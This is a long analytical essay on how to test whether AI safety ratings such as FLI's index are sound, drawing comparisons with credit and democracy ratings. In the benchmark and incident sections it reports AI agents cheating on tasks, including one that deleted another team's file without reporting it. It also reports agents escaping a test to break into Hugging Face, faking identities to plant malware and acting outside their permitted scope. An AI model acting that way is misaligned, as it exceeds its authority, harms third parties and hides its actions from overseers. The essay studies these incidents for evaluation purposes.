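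The Treasury was right about the error, but that didn't prove the grade was wrong. To prove it, someone would have had to put the corrected figure through S&P's method and get a AAA rating. Outsiders couldn't do that, because an S&P committee made the final judgement. An AI developer that finds a mistake in FLI's grading sheets has the same problem.

Later events can't settle the dispute either. The United States has not defaulted since, but a borrower rated AA+ would be very unlikely to default in that time anyway. Fitch lowered its grade in 2023 and Moody's in 2025, but they had more years of rising debt to consider, so their decisions don't show that S&P was right in 2011.

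### Do agencies underrate African governments?

African leaders accuse S&P, Moody's and Fitch of misjudging the risk of lending to the continent, according to allAfrica's *African Union to Launch Continent's First Credit Rating Agency in Mauritius* (2026). A lower rating usually means a higher interest rate, so an unfairly low one would leave governments with less money for schools and hospitals.

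There is some evidence of bias. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) compared nine agencies based in six countries. It found that agencies gave better grades than the economic data would predict to their home countries and to countries with close economic and cultural ties to home. This would put African governments at a disadvantage with agencies based in New York and London. In 2023 the United Nations Development Programme compared the three agencies' grades with those of Trading Economics, a data company whose model leaves out analysts' judgement, and estimated that less subjective ratings could save African countries up to $74.5 billion.

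The evidence against a large bias is also substantial. Fuchs and Gehring found that economic and political conditions explained most of the differences between countries' grades. Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all defaulted between 2020 and 2023, after the agencies had rated them deep in speculative grade. The UN estimate shows that two kinds of rating disagree, but it doesn't show which is more accurate, because human analysts may notice real risks that a model leaves out.

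If the complaint is right, African governments should default less often than other governments with the same grade, but there are too few of them to test this quickly. Suppose agencies give 30 African governments a B, and governments elsewhere with that grade default at a rate of 3% a year. If the grades are accurate, the expected number of African defaults over ten years is nine. If the true risk is half as high, it is 4.5. Three or fewer defaults would be hard to explain by chance if the grades were accurate, but even if the complaint is right, the chance of so few is only about one in three.

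Low grades could also cause some of the defaults they seem to predict, by making it more expensive for governments to borrow. A faster test would be to examine the adjustments that analysts make to the results of their agency's own model. If analysts lower African countries' grades more often than those of other countries with similar economic data, and the adjustments don't improve the prediction of defaults, African governments have a good case that their grades are unfair.

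The African Union has set up a rival to the three big credit rating agencies. The Africa Credit Rating Agency opened on 7 October 2026, eight years after the union first endorsed the idea. Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026) reports that the agency is privately run, funds itself and bars governments from owning shares. It will grade companies as well as governments, and may cover countries that the big three don't rate, since only 32 African states have grades from them. The African Union says the new agency will complement the existing ones.

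Higher grades from the new agency wouldn't prove that the old agencies' grades were biased. The African Union hopes the new agency will help reduce the cost of debt, which is a reason to check whether its grades are too generous. At the launch, Mauritius's financial services minister, Jyoti Jeetun, said that the agency's credibility would depend on good analysis, open methods and independence, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). The agency will also need a record of defaults, which takes years to build.

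### Do FLI's grades predict cheating by AI agents?

AI has no equivalent of a default, but researchers can measure particular kinds of bad behaviour. In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan published a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

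The table combines results from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) with FLI's Summer 2026 grades:

| Developer | FLI's overall grade | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
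| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The two sets of results agree a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers FLI rated highest, made the seven models that cheated least. Grok 4.7, made by xAI, which has an F, cheated in about half its runs. InternetUA adds that open models from Z.ai, which has a D-, were also among the worst. FLI finished collecting evidence in June, before the newest of these models came out, so its grades could not have reflected these results.

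The order differs for the top two companies, since Anthropic leads FLI's index but its models cheated about four to five times as often as OpenAI's. FLI did rank OpenAI first for Risk Assessment, but that domain covers how a company tests its models rather than how the models behave.

Ranking the developers by their best scores in the table gives a rank correlation of 0.80 with FLI's ratings. Four developers can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those give a correlation at least that high, so a random order would reach it 17% of the time. Using Google's worst score instead puts Google behind xAI and lowers the correlation to 0.60.

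Google's results also show the limits of a single grade for a whole company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and the 55-percentage-point gap between them is larger than the 50-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Differences among Google's three models account for about 41% of the variance in the table's eight scores, and no company-level grade could predict that part. The share could be different across all 20 models that Gray Swan tested.

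A business choosing a model should therefore look at that model's own results. These results can also be evidence about the company's safety practice. Either Google knew that one of its models cheated in most runs and released it anyway, or its testing missed something important.

OpenAI and Anthropic ranked in the opposite order on a different test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often models cheated on cybersecurity tasks by leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates may be higher because the institute's AI monitor could miss some cases.

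Both results could be right. The institute tested older models on hacking tasks, while Gray Swan tested newer ones on more ordinary work. OpenAI may have reduced cheating in its newer models, or its models may be more likely to cheat when the task is to break into something. A rater's prediction in June that Anthropic's models would cheat less than OpenAI's would have matched the July result but not the December one.

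### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, the same month FLI ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident is weaker evidence against the index than it may seem. FLI gave OpenAI only a C+ in that domain, which doesn't imply that nothing would go wrong. A company can also test its models thoroughly while isolating its test systems poorly.

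The index would deserve credit for predicting the break-in only if FLI had stated beforehand which grades should go with which kinds of incident. A defender of the index could point to OpenAI's D+ for Existential Safety, which includes internal monitoring of models, but it is too easy to find a matching grade after an event.

A single incident is evidence about a developer's safety practice, but it doesn't settle whether that practice is poor. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year and a careless one has a 30% chance. If a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, one break-in raises the chance that it is careless from 50% to 75% (0.30 ÷ 0.40), while a year without one lowers it only to 44%. A year without a serious incident at Mistral or DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that their low grades are wrong.

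On 5 August, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that an agent faked identities to plant malware. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that the institute's evaluation caught agents running on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models taking unauthorised actions online.

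These cases make the first one harder to dismiss as bad luck. But they don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less safe than their rivals, because nobody has published results from the same tests on every developer's agents.

### How many incidents would a fair test need?

Suppose two developers run their agents for the same number of hours, and one has twice the other's incident rate. On average, that developer will have two-thirds of their combined incidents. To show that the difference is real, someone has to rule out that the two rates are equal and the counts differ only by chance.

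The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding one that exists. If *p* is the worse developer's expected share, the total number of incidents needed is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

With *p* = 2/3, this comes to 68, and an exact calculation gives about 70. Out of 70 incidents, the worse developer would have about 47 on average, and it would need at least 44 for the difference to pass the test. Larger differences take fewer incidents to detect:

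| Worse developer's rate compared with its rival's | Total incidents needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 195 |
| 2 times | about 70 |
| 3 times | about 30 |
| 5 times | about 15 |

With ten incidents split between two developers, the test would detect a difference in their rates only if the split were at least nine to one. If one developer's rate were twice the other's, a split that extreme would occur only about 10% of the time, so the test would usually miss the difference.

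If the two developers had ten serious incidents a year between them, collecting 70 would take seven years. By then, both would have replaced their models and much of their safety practice. S&P doesn't have this problem because it grades so many companies, about 6,800 at the start of 2024, judging from its figures. Crash-test raters can likewise check their results against thousands of road deaths.

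A rater could combine developers into a better-graded group and a worse-graded group, since a group accumulates incidents faster than a single developer does. But one unusually careless developer could then make its whole group look bad.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Counting each agent separately would give OpenAI 700 incidents, even though one containment failure caused them all. If each cause produced three incidents on average, a fair comparison would need roughly 210 incidents instead of 70.

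### Unequal use and honest reporting

A fair comparison also has to account for exposure, meaning how many opportunities each developer's models had to cause an incident. Here is an invented example:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 20 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 4 | 10 |

Developer A has twice as many incidents as the other developer but fewer per hour of use. AI companies rarely publish figures like these, and hours may not be the right unit. An agent that spends an hour editing a spreadsheet has fewer chances to do damage than one that spends an hour looking for security flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability, so a company that never ran such tests couldn't have had that accident.

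Public collections of incidents don't solve this. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports and describes them as "not verified events". An AI classifier labelled 41% of them negligible and 3.4% severe. A popular coding agent will attract more reports than a little-used one, even if they behave equally well.

The number of incidents also depends on who looks for them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared. A company that shares no models can't appear in that part of the list. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks, which is the main advantage of Gray Swan's figures over a count of incidents.

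The public total also depends on how many incidents a company detects and how many of those it discloses:

known incidents = true rate × exposure × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents, finds 9 and publishes 8, while a careless developer has 30, finds 6 and publishes 3. Anyone who judged safety by the number of public incidents would rate the careless developer as safer.

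The Future of Life Institute added an indicator on major safety incidents to the Summer 2026 index. It covers the company's response as well as the incident itself, which should reduce the penalty for disclosing incidents honestly. Another indicator gives credit for reporting incidents to governments. But a developer that discloses an incident nobody else knew about may still lose more on the incident indicator than it gains for reporting.

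The new indicator will also make the index harder to check. If experts lower a developer's grade because of its incidents, the grade will match its incident record even if the other indicators are worthless. FLI could avoid this by recalculating each edition's grades without the incident indicator and comparing them only with later incidents.

American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine. A rater of AI companies could similarly reduce the penalty for honesty by giving credit for incidents that a company finds and explains itself, and deducting more for those that a journalist, a victim or an outside auditor finds first.

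## When a score changes, has the developer changed or the rubric?

A new indicator, such as the one FLI added on safety incidents, can lower a developer's grade even if the developer's practices haven't changed. Anyone who compares two editions of a rating therefore needs to separate changes in practice from changes in the rubric. The most direct way is to regrade the old evidence under the new rules.

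### Splitting a change into two parts

The change in a score is the sum of a rubric effect and a practice effect:

rubric effect = old practice under the new rubric − old practice under the old rubric

practice effect = new practice under the new rubric − old practice under the new rubric

Here are invented scores for one developer:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's practice | 60 | 45 |
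| This year's practice | 66 | 48 |

The published score fell from 60 to 48. The rubric change lowered it by 15 points and better practice raised it by 3, so a headline saying the developer had become less safe would be wrong.

An analyst could also measure the change in practice under the old rubric. The change in practice would then add 6 points, and the change in rubric would subtract 18. The results differ because the old rubric gives more credit for whatever the developer improved. Both calculations show that practice improved. If they disagreed, the answer would depend on which rubric better describes safe practice.

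A score can also change because graders become stricter or the rater's staff search more thoroughly, so the same people should grade both years' evidence if possible. A lower grade for the same precautions could be correct if the developer's models have changed. For example, last year's precautions may no longer be enough if a new model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

### Why did Stanford's average fall?

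The average score in Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in transparency, but they also say that changes in the indicators, the companies, the models and the way evidence was gathered could have contributed.

The change in companies accounts for about 11 of the 17 points. Five companies left the index after averaging 63 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged 22. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49:

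| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points | Change as a share of the 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | +48% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | +29% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | −5% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | −10% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | −13% |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | −12% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | −29% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | −48% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | −67% |

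Only nine of the rubric's 100 indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. The researchers adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some indicators became harder to meet. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Others became easier. For instance, a company now had to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them.

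A uniformly harder rubric can't explain these results by itself, because it would have lowered every company's score by the same number of points or the same percentage. Theactual changes differed on both measures, and two companies' scores rose. The rubric could still explain much of the difference if the new indicators happened to cover Meta's and Mistral's weakest areas. Checking this would require grading their 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

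The change in evidence gathering doesn't explain the pattern well either. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Stanford's team wrote the first drafts for Anthropic and Mistral in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic only 5, though Anthropic discussed its draft at length with the researchers, which may have protected its score. Mistral had also switched its main model from one with public weights to one with secret weights, a real loss of openness.

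The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies stopped publishing:

- AI21 Labs stated the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, then gave no answer.
- Meta gave the type and number of chips it used for training in 2024, but only the type in 2025. It also published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

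A harder rubric can't make a company withdraw information. But these examples don't show how many points the real decline accounts for. Stanford could get a cleaner estimate by comparing the nine returning companies' scores on the nine unchanged indicators. The sample would be small, with 81 marks in each year, but the companies and rules would be the same.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier rise in the index's average score, from 37 to 58 in about seven months. The indicators were the same, but companies now submitted their own reports. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 with the same model, and about half of its 2024 points came from information it had not published before. The company had become more transparent, but its model was no safer.

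### Changes at SaferAI and FLI

SaferAI's 2024 scores are not comparable with its later ones, which cover only safety frameworks. Converted to percentages, Anthropic's score went from 44% to 34% and xAI's from 0% to 16%. Anthropic's score may have fallen only because SaferAI no longer counts research and test reports. xAI's rise is probably more genuine, because xAI had no framework in 2024 and published one the next year.

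Stelling and colleagues narrowed their scope partly because companies' reports on individual models vary so much in depth, even within one company. They now keep the method fixed so that readers can follow a company's progress. A fixed method can reveal changes like xAI's removal of specific capability thresholds between the draft and final versions of its framework. xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. Stelling and colleagues also found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and they recommend change logs that explain each revision.

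The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its rubric much less. It kept 35 indicators from its Winter 2025 edition and added two to the Current Harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. It also added an expert to the panel and gave graders background notes on US state laws.

Even this small change could explain OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C, because its overall score was 0.02 short of a C+. If the experts weighted the nine indicators in Current Harms equally and marked OpenAI about half a grade point lower on the two new ones than on the other seven, its domain score would fall by 0.12 and its overall score by 0.02.

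The new indicators can't explain much of xAI's fall from a D to an F. Its overall score dropped by at least 0.35, from 1.0 or more to 0.65. If the indicators were weighted equally, even a zero on both new ones would have lowered its score by less than 0.04. The rest of the drop must come from changes in xAI's practice, the graders or the evidence they saw, which no longer included xAI's answers to FLI's survey.

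A developer that dropped its ban on military use last year may lose marks now for a change the old rubric did not cover. FLI could separate the effect of the new rubric from that of changes in the developer's practices by asking its experts to grade the Winter evidence on both new indicators.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its own commitments in February 2026, so a lower mark for those commitments would reflect that change rather than a new rubric. The first version of its safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 no longer includes that commitment.

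Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the new version:

- **Unclear thresholds:** its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- **Slow government action:** the company had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but they gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
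- **Safeguards it couldn't achieve alone:** a report from the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it said this would go against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report.

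The change is smaller than it first appears. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. A footnote in the old policy also let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and that dropping it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They were critical at first but came to see the update more favourably, mainly because of the new reports and goals. However, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

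FLI's experts criticised the change, and the institute advised Anthropic to reverse it. Yet Anthropic got a C+ both before and after. Improvements elsewhere may have made up for the weaker promise, or the experts may have given it little weight. SaferAI's published study scored version 2.2 of the policy on a 65-criterion rubric, so scoring version 3.0 on the same criteria would show more clearly which marks rose or fell.

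A weaker promise doesn't always lead to weaker conduct. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The policy didn't have to require this, since Anthropic (2026) says in a log of changes to the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Anthropic should therefore have lost points in February on a rubric that scores commitments, but might have gained points in November on one that scores conduct.

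The delay doesn't restore the old promise, because outsiders can't count on the company to do the same again. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### Have the people who grade democracies become harsher?

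Political scientists disagree about whether democracy has declined or the people rating it have become stricter. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on things like press freedom and fair elections. Its scores show a worldwide decline over the past decade or so.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that require little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy and suggested that experts had become harsher over time. They accepted that they couldn't rule out a real decline that only expert judgement can detect.

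V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen and colleagues, 2024). They argued that simple facts leave out much of what democracy means. For example, a president who takes control of the courts and television stations can still hold elections on time. They also tested whether their coders had become harsher and found little evidence that they had.

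The reply weakens the claim that harsher experts explain the decline, but comparing the experts' ratings with each other would not reveal whether they had all become more pessimistic at the same time. To detect that, researchers need to compare the ratings with something that stays the same.

Anchoring vignettes can show whether scores differ because the cases differ or because the raters' standards do. A vignette is a short description of an invented case that everyone rates along with the real ones. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents reported having more, but they also rated the same invented people more generously than the Mexican respondents did. Correcting for this reversed the result.

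V-Dem asks its experts to rate vignettes, and some experts also rate more than one country, which makes it possible to compare their standards. If an expert on Peru also rates Chile and gives it lower marks than the Chilean experts do, that expert's ratings of Peru may be too harsh as well.

FLI could use both methods. It could write profiles of three or four fictional developers, from careless to excellent, and include them in every edition's grading sheets. Suppose the panel gave one of them 2.0 last year and 1.7 this year, while a real developer fell from 2.4 to 2.0. The panel's stricter standard would account for 0.3 of the real developer's 0.4-point fall, and a change in the developer or the rubric would account for the remaining 0.1.

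This correction assumes that experts judge invented and real companies by the same standard. They might not, because an invented company has no reputation and its evidence is tidier. FLI could check by asking returning experts to grade some of the previous edition's real evidence again. It could also calculate the change in grades given by returning members alone, which would remove the effect of the new member but would not show whether the others had become stricter.

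### How Chile's ranking moved without its laws

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company under their rules. Chile's position moved between 25th and 57th in the decade after 2006. It tended to rise under the conservative president Sebastián Piñera and fall under the socialist Michelle Bachelet, which made Bachelet seem bad for business.

In January 2018 the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile and said that changes in method had caused much of the movement in its ranking. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the rankings with a consistent method and found that Chile's position had been much steadier. Romer had suggested that politics might have influenced the changes, but he soon said he had seen no sign of manipulation.

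Investigators did later find manipulation in other countries' rankings. The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials. China was ranked 78th when it should have been 85th. The firm also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. The World Bank then stopped publishing the rankings.

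Outsiders could discover the problem with Chile by recalculating the scores, because the bank published its data and methods. Recalculation would not have exposed the changes to China's data, because the published figures were themselves wrong. An AI rater therefore needs to publish more than its marks and weights. SaferAI's published quotations are a better protection, because anyone can check them against the company's own document.

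### When companies learn the rubric

A score can also rise because the developer has learned what earns credit. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The formula at the start of this section would count such a rise as better practice, because the developer's documents changed while the rubric stayed the same.

Better paperwork can raise a company's score on Stanford's index considerably. In 2025, companies could respond to their first scores. On average, they clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators and gained about 10 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of the changes added new information, and others explained more clearly what the company had already published. Almost all of IBM's answers also followed the format of the researchers' examples. A shared format makes answers easier to compare, but on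 a safety rubric, a company could copy the format of a good policy without having staff to carry it out.

Longer answers aren't always more informative. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a standard statement that the information was proprietary. It earned no points for these answers, but a grader impressed by length might have given it some.

Ratings can also improve what companies do. Bommasani and colleagues describe Lauren Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the project's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that its 2018 index had a clear influence. Interviews like these can show that a company rewrote its policies because of a rating, but they are weaker evidence that its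 users had more privacy afterwards.

An audit of face recognition gives stronger evidence because it tested products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported large differences in how accurately systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii classified people from different demographic groups. Bommasani and colleagues recount that when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again, all three companies had reduced the differences considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had differences as large as those first found in the other three companies' systems, so the audit probably caused the improvement. But the second audit used the same photographs, so some of the improvement could have come from preparing for that particular test.

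To check whether developers are preparing specifically for its rubric, an AI safety rater could keep some indicators unpublished until after it has graded them. Suppose developers' scores rise by 20 points on the published indicators but only 5 on unpublished ones of similar difficulty. About 15 points of the rise would then be specific to what the companies knew the rater would check. Some of those 15 points could still reflect worthwhile changes, such as appointing a risk officer, even if a company made them to earn credit. An auditor could find out whether the officer has ever delayed a release.

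## How can the tests be combined to judge a bad grade?

Audits can reveal what a company really does, but they are expensive and can't show whether a rubric's standard is too high. Anyone judging a bad grade therefore has to combine several tests, and it makes sense to start with the cheap ones.

### A procedure in six steps

1. State the exact claim. "Mistral takes fewer precautions than DeepSeek" is a claim about order. "Mistral's precautions deserve an F" is about level, and "Mistral's precautions are too weak for the models it releases" is about actual safety. Evidence for one of these may not support the others.
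2. List the rival explanations and cross off any that can't apply. For example, eNCA reports that Mistral joined FLI's index for the first time in July 2026, so it had no earlier grade for a new rubric to lower.
3. Work out what each remaining explanation predicts.
4. Run the cheapest test that would give different results under different explanations.
5. Rescore. Correct any faults for every developer, recalculate the grades, and give a range where evidence is missing.
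6. Report which claim the evidence supports, which explanations remain, and what finding would change the conclusion.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong indicators | The grade rises once the rater drops the faulty indicators for everyone | Recalculate without them |
| Silence | The developer has records that it hasn't published | Ask to see them in confidence |
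| Graders or weights | Other graders or weights give a better grade | Vary the weights, then regrade a sample |
| Unreachable standard | Even developers that try hard score badly | Look up the best mark any developer earned |
| Changed rubric | Old evidence gets a lower grade under the new rules | Regrade the previous edition's evidence |
| Poor practice | Direct tests also find weaknesses | Look up the models' results on outside benchmarks |

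A cheap test is useless if every explanation predicts the same result, as with another rating built from the same public documents.

### How much should a finding change the odds?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of the finding if the first explanation is true, divided by its chance if the second is true. Multiplying by it updates the odds:

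odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks a developer is as likely to have skipped tests for biological weapons capability as to have run them, so the odds of skipping start at 1 to 1. The developer's technical report doesn't mention such tests. If 90% of developers that skip the tests and 30% of those that run them would omit them from their reports, the ratio is 3 and the odds of skipping become 3 to 1.

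An outside laboratory then finds that the model helps with dangerous biology requests. If laboratories would find this for 50% of developers that skip the tests and 25% of those that run them, the ratio is 2, and the odds become 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent under each explanation. Suppose the second finding is instead a low mark from a rater who read the same technical report. That rater would probably give a low mark whether or not the tests took place, perhaps 95% of the time if the developer skipped them and 90% if it ran them. The ratio is then only 1.06, and the odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. Multiplying by 2 would count the same omission from the report twice.

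A good inspection can outweigh both of the original findings. If an auditor would confirm the tests for 80% of developers that ran them, and mistakenly for 4% of those that didn't, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 (4% divided by 80%). It would cut the odds that the developer didn't run the tests from 6:1 to 0.3:1, a probability of 23%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has enough data on AI developers to estimate the real ones. The calculation is still useful because it makes the analyst ask how often a careful developer would produce the same finding. An analyst should publish the ratios as well as the conclusion, since people may start from different odds. Someone who began at 1 to 4, for example, would reach only 1.5 to 1 after multiplying by ratios of 3 and 2.

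### When the rubric is faulty and the practice is poor

The odds of "faulty rubric" against "poor practice" have no clear meaning, because both can be true. The analyst needs cases that don't overlap and that cover every possibility. "Poor" also needs a definition, such as less testing than Google DeepMind does. In this invented example, all four cases are equally likely before the rater publishes a grade:

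| Case | Chance before the grade | Chance of a low grade in this case | Chance after a low grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor practice, sound rubric | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| Poor practice, faulty rubric | 25% | 80% | 33% |
| Adequate practice, sound rubric | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Adequate practice, faulty rubric | 25% | 60% | 25% |

After a low grade, the chance of poor practice is 71% and the chance of a faulty rubric is 58%. These add up to more than 100% because cases with both problems count towards both figures.

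If the developer proves that the rubric is faulty, only the second and fourth cases remain, and the chance of poor practice falls from 71% to 57%. This removes most of the grade's value as evidence, but it doesn't show that the developer's safety practice is good.

### What makes an objection strong?

A developer's objection to a grade deserves more weight if it does four things:

- **It names an indicator.** The critics of BLOOM-Z's transparency score listed the questions they considered inapplicable. Google DeepMind said only that the ratings left out some of its safety work, which gave the raters nothing specific to check.
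- **It supplies evidence.** A developer can point to a published document, or let an auditor see a confidential one.
- **It would apply equally to rivals.** If a rater drops a question about users because a research project has none, it should drop the question for every such project. A correction that helps only the company asking for it may be a favour.
- **It changes the score once corrected.** The US Treasury's complaint about S&P fell short here, because nobody could show that the corrected figure would have produced a AAA rating.

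The rater should fix an error even if the grade stays the same.

### Does Mistral deserve its F?

Mistral's F is a fair grade for the safety practice the company had shown publicly by June 2026. Its actual practice was probably poor too, though that is less certain. The evidence doesn't establish that Mistral was the worst of the nine developers.

Mistral objects that the index doesn't suit open models but names no indicator and gives no evidence. An analyst can still test the objection by rescoring the company. If Mistral got an A on the eight indicators that fit open models less well, and also on all four benchmarks, the survey and the superintelligence statement, its total would be at most about 1.4, a D+, assuming equal weights within each domain. Faults in those 14 indicators could therefore explain why Mistral got an F instead of a D+, but not why its grade is low.

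Mistral can't easily blame the rubric for marking down its missing safety framework, because it promised to publish one when it agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

However, Mistral might have an unpublished framework. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral among the signatories of the European Union's code. Stelling and colleagues write that signatories whose models pose systemic risks must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If Mistral has supplied one, it has still broken its promise to publish, but it may manage risks better than its public record suggests.

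Mistral's failure to answer FLI's survey is weak evidence of poor practice, since the company may not have wanted to spend time on it. Its 18 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index is also weak evidence. Mistral didn't write its own report for that index, so the score partly reflects the same failure to respond.

Stanford's index helps to test the complaint about openness. From the scores Wan and colleagues report, the five developers with open main models averaged 50, and the other eight averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead, because the other three open developers averaged 30. Mistral scored lower than all five, but Stanford assessed it on a model whose weights were secret, so a bias against open models couldn't have caused its low score.

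The best evidence on actual practice is the model's last place on all four benchmarks, which don't depend on what Mistral publishes.

An analyst could combine these findings to judge a modest claim, that Mistral did less to test and safeguard its models than the middle developer of the nine. The odds start at about even. These ratios are rough judgements, and each allows for the findings above it:

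| Finding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Last on all four benchmarks | 3 |
| No published framework, despite a promise | 2 |
| No reply to the survey | 1.2 |
| 18 out of 100 on Stanford's index | 1.1 |

Together they give odds of about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Treating the last three findings as independent, with a ratio of 2 each, would overstate the odds at 24 to 1. A sceptic who cut the first two ratios to 1.5 would still get about 3 to 1.

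The case for putting Mistral last is weaker. Mistral scored only 0.14 points below DeepSeek, and under the earlier assumptions about graders' errors, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two developers by 0.18 points.

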